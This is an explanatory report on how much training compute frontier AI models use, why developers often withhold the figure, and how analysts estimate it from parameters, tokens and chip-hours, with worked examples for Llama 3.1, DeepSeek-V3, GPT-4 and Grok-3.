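# Undisclosed training compute: what can be known about the scale of frontier AI models

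## Training compute and why forecasters measure it

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The largest known training runs took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s is a unit of speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second. People who study the pace of AI use training compute as their main measure of a model's scale. The companies that train the largest models have mostly stopped publishing it, so outside researchers have to estimate it.

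### Basic terms

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion of them. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues split about 16 billion words of web text into about 23 billion tokens, or roughly 1.4 tokens per word.

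Training starts with pretraining, usually the longest phase. The model receives a passage and predicts the next token, and an algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the correct token more probable. Llama 2 70B was pretrained on two trillion tokens. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks such figures, estimates that this took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The amount of computation grows with the number of parameters and tokens, since each token has to pass through the model.

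Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, people or software score the attempts, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more likely. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 to predict the next token and then fine-tuned it with RL based on human feedback. A developer can build several released models on one base model. Epoch AI counts the base model's full training compute toward each of them, along with the compute used in later phases.

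A model's total parameter count can be badly misleading about its scale if the model is a mixture of experts. This design divides much of the network into blocks ("experts"), and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, needs about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary, "dense" model with 50 billion parameters. Epoch AI counts only the active experts when it works out a model's compute from its architecture.

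### Scaling laws

Forecasters measure compute because language models improve predictably as it increases. Kaplan and colleagues trained a wide range of language models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured each one's loss on text it had not seen. Loss (cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity) is the average error of a model's next-token predictions, and it is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. As compute rose, loss fell along a smooth curve, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide made little difference.

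Researchers call such a curve a scaling law and commonly write it as

L = E + A / Cᵃ

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is a floor that the loss approaches as compute grows but never goes below. *Fast and Simplex* (2025), a paper on a modified model architecture, identifies this floor with the entropy of natural text. Language is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model could not always predict a writer's next word. The constant A sets the size of the part of the loss that compute can remove, and the exponent a determines how quickly that part shrinks.

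The exponent is small. Kaplan and colleagues, whose original formula had no floor, put it at about 0.05. With that value, ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times more compute. Developers who rely on scale therefore need enormous increases in compute. The small exponent also makes the formula a poor way to infer a model's compute from its loss, because a 10 percent error in the loss makes the compute estimate wrong by a factor of seven or eight.

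The curve describes training that uses its compute budget well, so a developer who trains too large a model on too little data will get a higher loss than the curve predicts. For that reason, *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits the formula only to the lowest loss reached at each level of compute. The constants also change between experimental settings, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

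Within a single developer's setup, though, the fit can be very good. OpenAI applied the same formula to small models that used no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and, shortly after the GPT-4 run began, accurately predicted its final loss. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from a subset of HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. Other abilities were harder to predict. For example, GPT-4 reversed the trend on one task where earlier models had done worse as they grew.

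### Why compute became the yardstick

To compare models from different years, forecasters need a measure that keeps the same meaning over time. Training compute does this better than benchmark scores, which stop separating models once most of them get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's database goes back to 1950, and its staff apply the same counting rules throughout. They count a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP, and for old systems that worked with whole numbers, they count whole-number operations instead.

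The FLOP is not a fully constant unit, however, because developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to shorter, less precise formats. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for this, so it counts a 16-bit multiplication the same as a 32-bit one. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025 edition) credits lower-precision formats with an eightfold reduction in the power needed for a given amount of training compute. The change in precision matters when comparing models with similar training compute, but much less when they are six or eight orders of magnitude apart, as models from different decades are.

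Compute is also useful to forecasters because it is tied to physical resources and spending. To perform more operations, a developer must install more chips, run them for longer, or buy faster ones, and chips cost money and draw power. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) puts the cost of a run of 10²³ FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and Epoch AI's 2025 page puts the cost of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at tens of millions. A forecaster who expects investment or electricity supply to hit a limit can translate that limit into FLOP, and an analyst who knows roughly how many chips a company has can estimate an upper limit on what it could have trained.

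Measuring compute is useful because compute has historically had a large bearing on what models can do. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, attributes AI progress mainly to scale, on the ground that more compute, power and data have consistently produced better systems. OpenAI's GPT series was long the standard example. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, successive GPT releases were each about a hundred times larger than the one before. Many observers found GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointing, and GPT-5 followed that summer without the usual jump in size. Another hundredfold increase would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining.

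So compute is a much better guide to capability over long stretches than to the difference between two neighbouring models. Developers also tend to spend their largest budgets on their best methods, so compute and methods have improved together, and the historical correlation by itself cannot show how much each contributed.

Forecasters nonetheless use compute figures to project the size of future training runs, by measuring how fast the largest runs have grown and extending the trend. They also use them to estimate how much of past progress came from more compute and how much from better methods, which the raw correlation does not show. Legislators use compute as a regulatory threshold, as in the European Union's AI Act, which places additional requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

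### Epoch AI's database

Most published trends in training compute come from one public source, Epoch AI's database of AI models. The database began as the dataset for the report *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, and Epoch AI, founded in 2021, has extended it since. In late November 2026 it listed 3,731 models. Staff take a model's training compute from the developer's publication where they can. Otherwise they estimate it from the model's size and training data, from the hardware and the length of the training run, or, when little else is available, from benchmark scores.

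Epoch AI sorts models into three overlapping categories, and a trend can look different depending on which one the analyst chose.

| Category | What qualifies a model | Entries, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notable | At least one of: state-of-the-art results, many citations, over a million monthly users, high training cost, historical significance | 1,128 |
| Large-scale | More than 10²³ FLOP of training compute | 521, including models that only may have passed the line |
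| Frontier | Among the top five by training compute at the time of release | 138 |

Models are classed as notable more for their influence than their size. The category includes current commercial models and the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning systems. A model qualifies on cost if its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is higher. For citations, Epoch AI's inclusion criteria require more than 5,000, but the summary on its main database page gives 1,000. Where a developer trained several sizes of one model, Epoch AI favours the version that used the most compute.

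The large-scale threshold has stayed fixed as training runs have grown. The first models to cross it were DeepMind's Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, in 2017. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5,000 times the threshold.

What counts as a frontier model changes as the field advances, and Epoch AI has also changed its definition. In July 2026 it still defined a frontier model as one in the top ten at release, but by early October it had narrowed this to the top five. Growth rates for "frontier" models from before and after the change may therefore describe different sets of models.

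Each entry also has a label for its uncertainty. "Confident" means that Epoch AI sees a 90 percent chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the recorded one. The factor is 10 for "Likely" and about 30 for "Speculative". Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" entry because its estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. Rahman and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with a smaller open model implies a central figure of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would give a "Speculative" range of about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶. The European threshold of 10²⁵ is well inside that range, although the label covers a whole class of entries and may not be the best estimate of the error for GPT-4 in particular.

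The database has a compute figure for 1,429 of its 3,731 models, or 38 percent, compared with 64 percent for parameter counts. Many of these gaps do little harm, since no forecast depends on the exact compute of a minor research model, but more prominent models lack figures too. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues could confirm 81 models above 10²³ FLOP and listed another 86 that might exceed it but whose developers had released too little information to tell. Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora were among the notable models without a known figure. More recently, Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found no compute estimate for 19 of 27 selected closed models, those whose developers do not release the trained parameters, while all 35 models with downloadable parameters had one.

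Nobody can rank a model by compute without a figure for its compute, so a very large run that its developer keeps quiet about may never enter the frontier list. Epoch AI says its counts of models above given thresholds cover only announced, notable models whose compute it can estimate. Grok 4 dates from July 2025 and was still at the top more than a year later, which could mean that no one had trained anything larger, or that no one outside the companies had enough information to tell. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's compute even when it showed that compute predicts loss. Its chart sets GPT-4's compute to 1 and shows every smaller model's compute as a fraction of that. Compute is therefore least well measured for the largest models, which are the ones that forecasts and legal thresholds mostly concern.

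## What AI companies publish about their largest training runs

Developers once routinely published how much compute they used to train a model. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI listed 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for the largest version, along with the parameter and token counts needed to check the figure. In 2022, Google reported that it had trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens using 6,144 of its own TPU v4 chips. It also reported the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieved. The run used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

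OpenAI broke with this practice in March 2023. Its technical report on GPT-4 omits the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons. In the following year, the largest published figures came from developers who let anyone download their models. In April 2024 the largest downloadable model was Falcon-180B, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi. Rahman and colleagues put its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of GPT-4's. Meta passed it that July with Llama 3.1 and reported a pretraining budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the central estimate for GPT-4.

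But Meta released its next flagship model, Llama 4, without a technical report, as Stanford University (2025) noted. Google published its documents on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned the company about its public commitments to release them.

Companies that sell access to closed models publish documents with their releases, usually called system cards or model cards. These can describe in great detail the risks the company tested for and the safeguards it added, while leaving out the model's size and what it took to train. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, June 2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disclosed which chips had trained which model, although public sources connect both companies with Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Outsiders can't fill these gaps by inspecting a model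 they can reach only through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. This was the most common form of release in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most detailed measure of what companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled it since 2023. It scores each company's flagship model on 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, the latest as of October 2026. For that edition, the researchers asked 23 companies for reports on their practices. Seven complied, and the researchers compiled the information themselves for another six. Two people scored every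 indicator independently and agreed 89 percent of the time. The companies could then contest the results.

Nine indicators concern compute. Two cover the amount of computation, one for the final training run and one that also includes experiments. The others cover the length of the run, the number and type of chips, who supplied them, energy use, carbon emissions, water use, and how the company divides its compute among teams.

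| Company | Model scored | Compute indicators met (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 9 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 2 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 1 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 1 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 0 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 0 |
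| OpenAI | o3 | 0 |

Even a score of one reflects very little disclosure. Google and xAI each received a single point, which must be for naming their compute provider, because nine companies name their provider and only nine meet any compute indicator. Anthropic and OpenAI met none of the nine compute indicators, but they met four of the five indicators on the safeguards built into their models.

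IBM and Writer are the only companies that disclose how much compute they used, and their models are small. IBM puts the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. Writer reports $7 million to $8 million for its model. By comparison, a single run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars. Wan and colleagues compared developers' transparency scores with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and found that developers were most secretive about the models that probably used the most compute.

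The average total score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. That drop exaggerates the change in company behaviour, because the researchers made several criteria stricter and kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. But some of the drop does reflect reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed 6 × 10²³ FLOP and an energy figure for its 2024 flagship, but gave neither for its 2025 one. Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, records that 74 percent of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30 percent in 2025. Lower participation especially affects what is known about compute, because several companies had published their FLOP totals for the first time in the 2024 reports.

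### Disclosure by developers of open models

Downloadable models are easier to study, but their documentation has also become thinner. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, October 2026) examined 41 releases from 17 model families. Developers had released the trained weights and little else for 27 of these, while the other 14 also came with training code and either the data or enough information to reconstruct them. The study applied 24 of the Transparency Index's indicators, four of them on compute, and counted only information about pretraining. A language model scored the releases first, and both researchers then checked every decision against the documents.

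In 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same family, the score fell in eleven, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. On the compute indicators, later releases gained credit six times and lost it ten times. The fully open models OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained credit for describing its hardware and lost the credit OLMo 2 had received for stating its compute. DeepSeek's scores fell from 6 for its first three releases to 5 for V3, 4 for V3.2 and 3 for V4-Flash.

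A developer could have lost these points without withdrawing anything, because Islam and Zaman gave a later release credit for older documentation only where the developer said that it still applied. Most of the releases they chose had a technical report, so the sample is probably better documented than open models in general.

Only two of the 41 releases, OLMo 2 and Cerebras-GPT, met the indicator for compute in the final run. Llama 3.1 did not, even though Meta had stated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, one of the most useful compute figures that any developer has published. The indicator also requires developers to explain how they measured or estimated the figure, and Meta had not. A low score is therefore evidence of incomplete documentation, but forecasters can't use it to determine whether a usable figure exists.

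Ríos and colleagues made a broader but shallower count for Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models. They took the 4,000 most downloaded models as of May 2026 and searched each one's description, linked paper and code repository for signs of the chips used in training. They found none for at least 40 percent. Nvidia chips accounted for most of the rest, or 1,581 of the 3,876 models the researchers could analyse. Their software counted strong signals, such as a mention of Nvidia's programming platform CUDA, as sufficient evidence. But a developer may mention CUDA only in instructions for running the model, so the true rate of disclosure could be lower. To estimate training compute, an analyst would also need the number of chips and the length of the run.

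For closed models, Ríos and colleagues used Epoch AI's list of notable models, which records the training hardware for only 38 percent of them. Some of those entries rely on outside reporting, so developers must have disclosed the hardware for even fewer.

### Why developers withhold the figures

Anyone who knows how much compute went into training a model can roughly estimate what the company spent on it. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies investing heavily in chips and data centres may deliberately withhold compute figures because they regard their compute as a competitive advantage. Meta, however, published the figure for Llama 3.1 even though the training run was expensive. Meta was giving that model away, so it had less to lose than a company that depends on selling access.

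Competition for customers is the most common explanation for why companies disclose so little. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that information about language models became scarce as they turned into rival products. Disclosure can also help a company compete. In its December 2024 report on V3, DeepSeek published the number of active parameters, training tokens and chip-hours used (about 2.8 million on Nvidia's H800), which made it look far more efficient than its American competitors. xAI advertised scale instead when it launched Grok 3 in February 2025. It named its Colossus cluster and claimed ten times the compute of earlier leading models, without saying how much compute those models had used.

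Both companies were competing when they published, so the two cases fit the competitive explanation better than they first appear to. Developers have a reason to release compute figures that make them look frugal or powerful. That could bias the public record, because they would be more likely to leave other runs unreported.

DeepSeek has since disclosed less about its hardware. According to news reports, it trained V4 on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, but Ríos and colleagues found no mention of training on Huawei chips in DeepSeek's model cards or technical reports. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which may give Chinese developers a political reason for silence as well as the commercial one.

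Legal risk explains secrecy about data much better than secrecy about compute. Copyright holders have sued several developers, and Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Such lawsuits give a developer good reason not to name its sources, but it can publish the number of tokens without identifying any book or website. Meta listed seven sources for the first Llama model, with the share of the data from each. For Llama 3.1, it gave only broad categories such as code and mathematics, but it still published the total amount of data. Compute estimates require that total, not the sources.

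The safety argument is also weak for the compute total alone. Details of training methods could help someone build a dangerous model, but the number of operations would add little to what they could learn from the open models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic and Google have cited security for other omissions, yet Wan and colleagues found that both disclose how they protect their model weights from theft, which seems more sensitive. A rival could learn from a compute total how large a run it would have to fund to catch up. That is a safety concern for anyone who fears a race between developers, but it is hard to separate from ordinary commercial interest.

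Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's own priorities affect disclosure more than outside pressures do, since some companies disclose nearly everything and others almost nothing. One company declined to take part, saying this kind of transparency did not suit a business that serves other businesses, although the top three scorers all have business customers. Their argument is convincing for the Index as a whole, but less so for compute at the frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each meet at most one compute indicator, so differences in company culture can explain little. Commercial pressure that they all share is a more likely reason for their low disclosure.

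### Reported, derivable, inferred and unknown

Because disclosure is uneven, similar-looking compute figures in a database can have very different origins. The developer may have published the figure, an analyst may have derived it from other numbers the developer published, or outsiders may have inferred it using their own assumptions. Some models have no usable figure.

Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1, but that figure covers only pretraining. The Transparency Index asks for compute across all stages of training, but to just one significant figure. A developer could report 1 × 10²⁵ for anything between 0.95 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is still far more precise than most outside estimates for closed models.

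DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which a standard formula converts to roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Compute can be estimated the same way for many open models, because anyone can count the parameters of a downloadable model and developers usually publish the amount of training data. Of the 41 releases Islam and Zaman examined, 37 met the indicator for data size. This helps explain why Costa's audit found compute estimates missing only for closed models.

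Some published numbers are more useful than others for estimating compute. AI21 Labs estimated that the training run it disclosed in 2024 used between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy and produced between 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon emissions. An analyst could make a fair estimate of the compute from the energy range, but an estimate from the emissions would be uncertain by a factor of 150.

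Outsiders have to infer GPT-4's training compute, using leaks, benchmark scores, prices or chip purchases to estimate the missing inputs. The result depends on how good those inputs are. xAI's claim that Grok 3 used "ten times" the compute of earlier models also requires inference. Converting it to FLOP requires an estimate of the earlier models' compute, and any error in that estimate carries over in full.

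Other details may indicate a model's scale when its training compute is unknown. To compile their list of possible large-scale models, Rahman and colleagues began with models published since 2022 that had no compute figure. They removed those with fewer than 3 billion parameters or 10 billion pieces of training data, and those that were only fine-tuned versions of other models. They then reviewed the rest by hand and removed any whose hardware or abilities suggested a smaller training run. This process showed that the remaining models could be large, but it could not determine how large they were.

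## Estimating compute from model size, data and hardware

When a developer hasn't published a model's training compute, an analyst can estimate it in two ways. Operation counting uses the size of the model and the number of tokens it processed. The hardware method uses the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe both methods in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*. Each is a short multiplication, and with good inputs either can come within about 20 percent of the true figure.

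### Counting operations

The usual formula for a language model is

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. If the developer runs the same data through the model several times, D includes every pass.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction by multiplying each parameter by an incoming number and adding the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse. At each layer, it calculates how the parameters affected the loss, which is used to correct them, and how the inputs affected it, which is used to correct earlier layers. Each calculation takes another multiplication and addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes four operations, twice as many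 as the forward pass.

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B. The model is dense, with 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is exactly the total Meta published. Meta probably used the same formula, so the match shows that its figures are consistent but doesn't show that anyone measured the operations separately.

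The formula leaves out the comparisons the model makes between tokens in the same passage, in a step called attention, because these comparisons involve no parameters. Nvidia's benchmarking guide for the 405B model gives 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a passage of 8,192 tokens, or about 6.5 per parameter per token, which is 9 percent more than the formula gives. The gap widens with longer passages, because doubling the length of a passage doubles the comparisons for each token in it. Meta trained the model on passages of up to 128,000 tokens in a late stage that covered about 800 billion tokens. Even if every passage had been that long, this stage would have added only about 12 percent to the total.

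For small models, the formula can overestimate compute. The original transformer, from the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, had 213 million parameters and processed about 7.5 billion tokens, so the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. In *Estimation*, the part of its documentation that explains these calculations, Epoch AI adds up the operations layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Much of the model consisted of tables that turn words into numbers. The model looks up one row at a time and does almost no arithmetic with the rest. In Llama 3.1 405B, a table of this kind holds about half a percent of the parameters, so the error is negligible.

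### Counting chip time

The hardware method uses a different formula:

C = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second its manufacturer lists. Nvidia's H100, which Meta used, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. No training run sustains that speed, because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI estimates typical utilization for large runs at 30 to 50 percent.

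Chips and time often come as a single figure, chip-hours. Meta's model card, which Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces on its cloud service, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. With 3,600 seconds in an hour and a utilization of 40 percent, the calculation is

(30.84 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The result is 16 percent higher than the operation count. Idle time explains most of the difference. Meta measured utilization of 38 to 43 percent only while the model was training. During one 54-day period, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, most of them from hardware faults, and a single failed chip could force the whole job to restart. Meta says useful training filled more than 90 percent of the elapsed time. Subtracting a full 10 percent lowers the estimate to 4.0 × 10²⁵, and the long-passage stage could account for the rest of the difference.

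The calculation can also be reversed to estimate utilization. If the run needed 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and took 30.84 million chip-hours, average utilization over those hours was about 35 percent. Analysts use this result to check the inputs. An implied utilization of 80 percent, for example, would mean that at least one input was wrong.

Copying errors can distort an estimate more than either formula does. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that Meta trained the 405B model on 16.55 trillion tokens, using 39.3 million GPU-hours. The token figure is what Meta's scaling experiments had recommended for a slightly smaller model, and the hours cover all three sizes of Llama 3.1. An analyst who applied 40 percent utilization to those hours would get 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 50 percent more than Meta's total. The article also treats the 54-day period as the length of pretraining. The run used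 30.84 million GPU-hours on 16,384 GPUs, so it must have lasted at least 78 days.

### A check on DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters in total, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). With its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high and would place DeepSeek-V3 above Llama 3.1 405B.

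DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic. Each chip therefore averaged about 343 trillion useful FLOP/s, or 35 percent of its 16-bit peak. However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit format with twice the peak speed, and utilization was only 17 percent of that peak. An analyst who knew about the FP8 training and applied the usual 40 percent to the 8-bit peak would have overestimated the compute by a factor of 2.3. Using the 16-bit peak would have given a much better estimate, even though much of the arithmetic was in FP8. FP8 doubles the speed of the arithmetic but not of the whole training run, because the chips still have to wait for data and DeepSeek kept some of the work in more precise formats.

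*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people have doubted DeepSeek's training figures. Outsiders can check the parameter count but must rely on DeepSeek for the number of training tokens and GPU-hours. The figures imply 35 percent utilization, so the stated hours were enough to process the stated tokens, but DeepSeek could have understated both the hours and the tokens.

The paper contrasts DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours, which include the later training stages, with Meta's 30.84 million for a model of similar or lower performance. Meta used 11 times as many chip-hours, and the operation counts of the two models differ by almost the same factor. The gap in chip-hours therefore comes mostly from the number of operations rather than the speed of the chips. DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer operations mainly because it uses a far smaller part of its network for each token.

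### GPT-4 and the problem of a single source

The only public inputs for estimating GPT-4's compute come from leaks. In June 2023, the programmer George Hotz said that the model consisted of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each. The following month, Patel and Wong (2023) published a more detailed account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, for SemiAnalysis, a firm that covers the chip industry. They said their information came from many sources but named none in the part outside the paywall. The paywalled details soon leaked, and The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarized them: about 1.8 trillion total parameters, 16 experts of roughly 111 billion parameters each, two experts active for each token, and about 13 trillion training tokens.

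The two active experts have 222 billion parameters between them. Together with the parts of the network that every token passes through, the leaked figure for active parameters is about 280 billion. Operation counting then gives

6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³) = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

According to the same leak, OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 percent utilization. The A100's 16-bit peak is 312 trillion FLOP/s, so the hardware method gives between 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The leak's own total is 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

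Both sets of inputs come from the same account, and whoever compiled it may have calculated some of the numbers from the others. In that case, they would agree whether or not they were true. Their agreement would be strong evidence if the two sets had come from separate sources, such as an engineer who knew the model and a supplier who knew the cluster.

The utilization figure looks like such a case. Dividing 2.15 × 10²⁵ by what 25,000 A100s could do at peak speed gives 32 percent over 100 days and 35 percent over 90, which is almost exactly the leaked range. A year later, SemiAnalysis repeated the total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ and the 90 to 100 days but gave the number of chips as about 20,000, which would require utilization of 40 to 44 percent. Since the total stayed the same when the chip count changed, it was probably calculated from the model's size and data, and utilization was then chosen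 to match it.

*A Really Big Computer* (Hotz, writing as geohot, 2023) uses the same 25,000 chips and about 90 days but puts the total at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which requires a utilization of about 50 percent. Without an independent figure for utilization, the leaked hardware details fit this total about as well as they fit SemiAnalysis's.

The agreement is some evidence against careless invention, since a person making up numbers might not have noticed that parameters, tokens, chips and days have to be consistent. It can't rule out an error that affects all the figures, such as a description of the wrong version of the model. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ adds little confirmation, because the second-hand reports behind it may well come from the same leak.

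### Grok-3 and public boasts

In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI estimates Grok-3's training compute at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on the training time, the available hardware, and public statements by xAI and its owner, Elon Musk. Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

Public statements are enough to rebuild an estimate of that size. Musk said that Grok-3 would need 100,000 H100s, compared with around 20,000 for Grok-2, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk says training next-gen Grok 3 will require 100,000 NVIDIA H100*. xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis had that many, and xAI announced that pretraining had ended in early January 2025. At 40 percent of the 16-bit peak, 100,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Three months at that speed would give 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and four months would give 4.1 × 10²⁶. Reaching Epoch AI's figure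 would take about 135 days, or somewhat less at higher utilization.

xAI also compared the new model with the old one. While Tom's Hardware reported Musk's claim of ten times Grok-2's compute, notes on the launch event by kasperjunge, in *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, record a range of 10 to 15 times. Epoch AI puts Grok-2 at 3.0 × 10²⁵, which gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ to 4.5 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3. The top of that range almost equals Epoch AI's figure, while Musk's plain "ten times" would make the run a third smaller. The comparison is also less independent of the hardware calculation than it looks, since Epoch AI's figure for Grok-2 rests on the same kind of statements.

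Comparisons of this sort can require judgement. Inflection AI said that it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4. But Inflection had reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch AI assumed that the better model had used at least as much, so it recorded 1.0 × 10²⁵ for both. This moved Inflection-2.5 from just below the European Union's threshold to the threshold itself.

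### How the errors add up

Most of the possible errors have a typical size. The table uses the models above where they provide one.

| Error | Example | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out attention | Llama 3.1 405B, passages of 8,192 tokens | 8 percent too low |
| Leaving out idle time | Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 10 percent too high |
| Guessing 40 percent utilization | True value between 30 and 50 percent | From 33 percent too high to 20 percent too low |
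| Using the 8-bit peak for a 16-bit run | Any run on H100s | 2 times too high |
| Counting repeated data once | Three passes over the data | 3 times too low |
| Using total instead of active parameters | GPT-4; DeepSeek-V3 | 6 times too high; 18 times too high |

Confusing total with active parameters causes the largest error. This is easy to avoid if the developer has published both numbers, but harder with closed models, where a rumour may give only the total. Hotz's version of GPT-4 and the later leak both give a total of nearly 1.8 trillion parameters. With two experts active per token, however, Hotz's version would have at least 440 billion active parameters and need more than one and a half times as much compute as the leaked version.

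Repeated data is harder to spot because a developer that reports a dataset of five trillion tokens may mean either the size of the collection or the number of tokens the model processed. Developers often repeat their best material, and if the model trained on any data more than once, counting each token once makes the compute estimate too low.

The number format matters mostly for the hardware method. When a paper doesn't state the format, Epoch AI infers it from the date and the developer. For example, OpenAI disclosed using about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100 for its image model ImageGPT. Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit format because a large company had trained the model in 2020, guessed a utilization of 30 percent, and estimated 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

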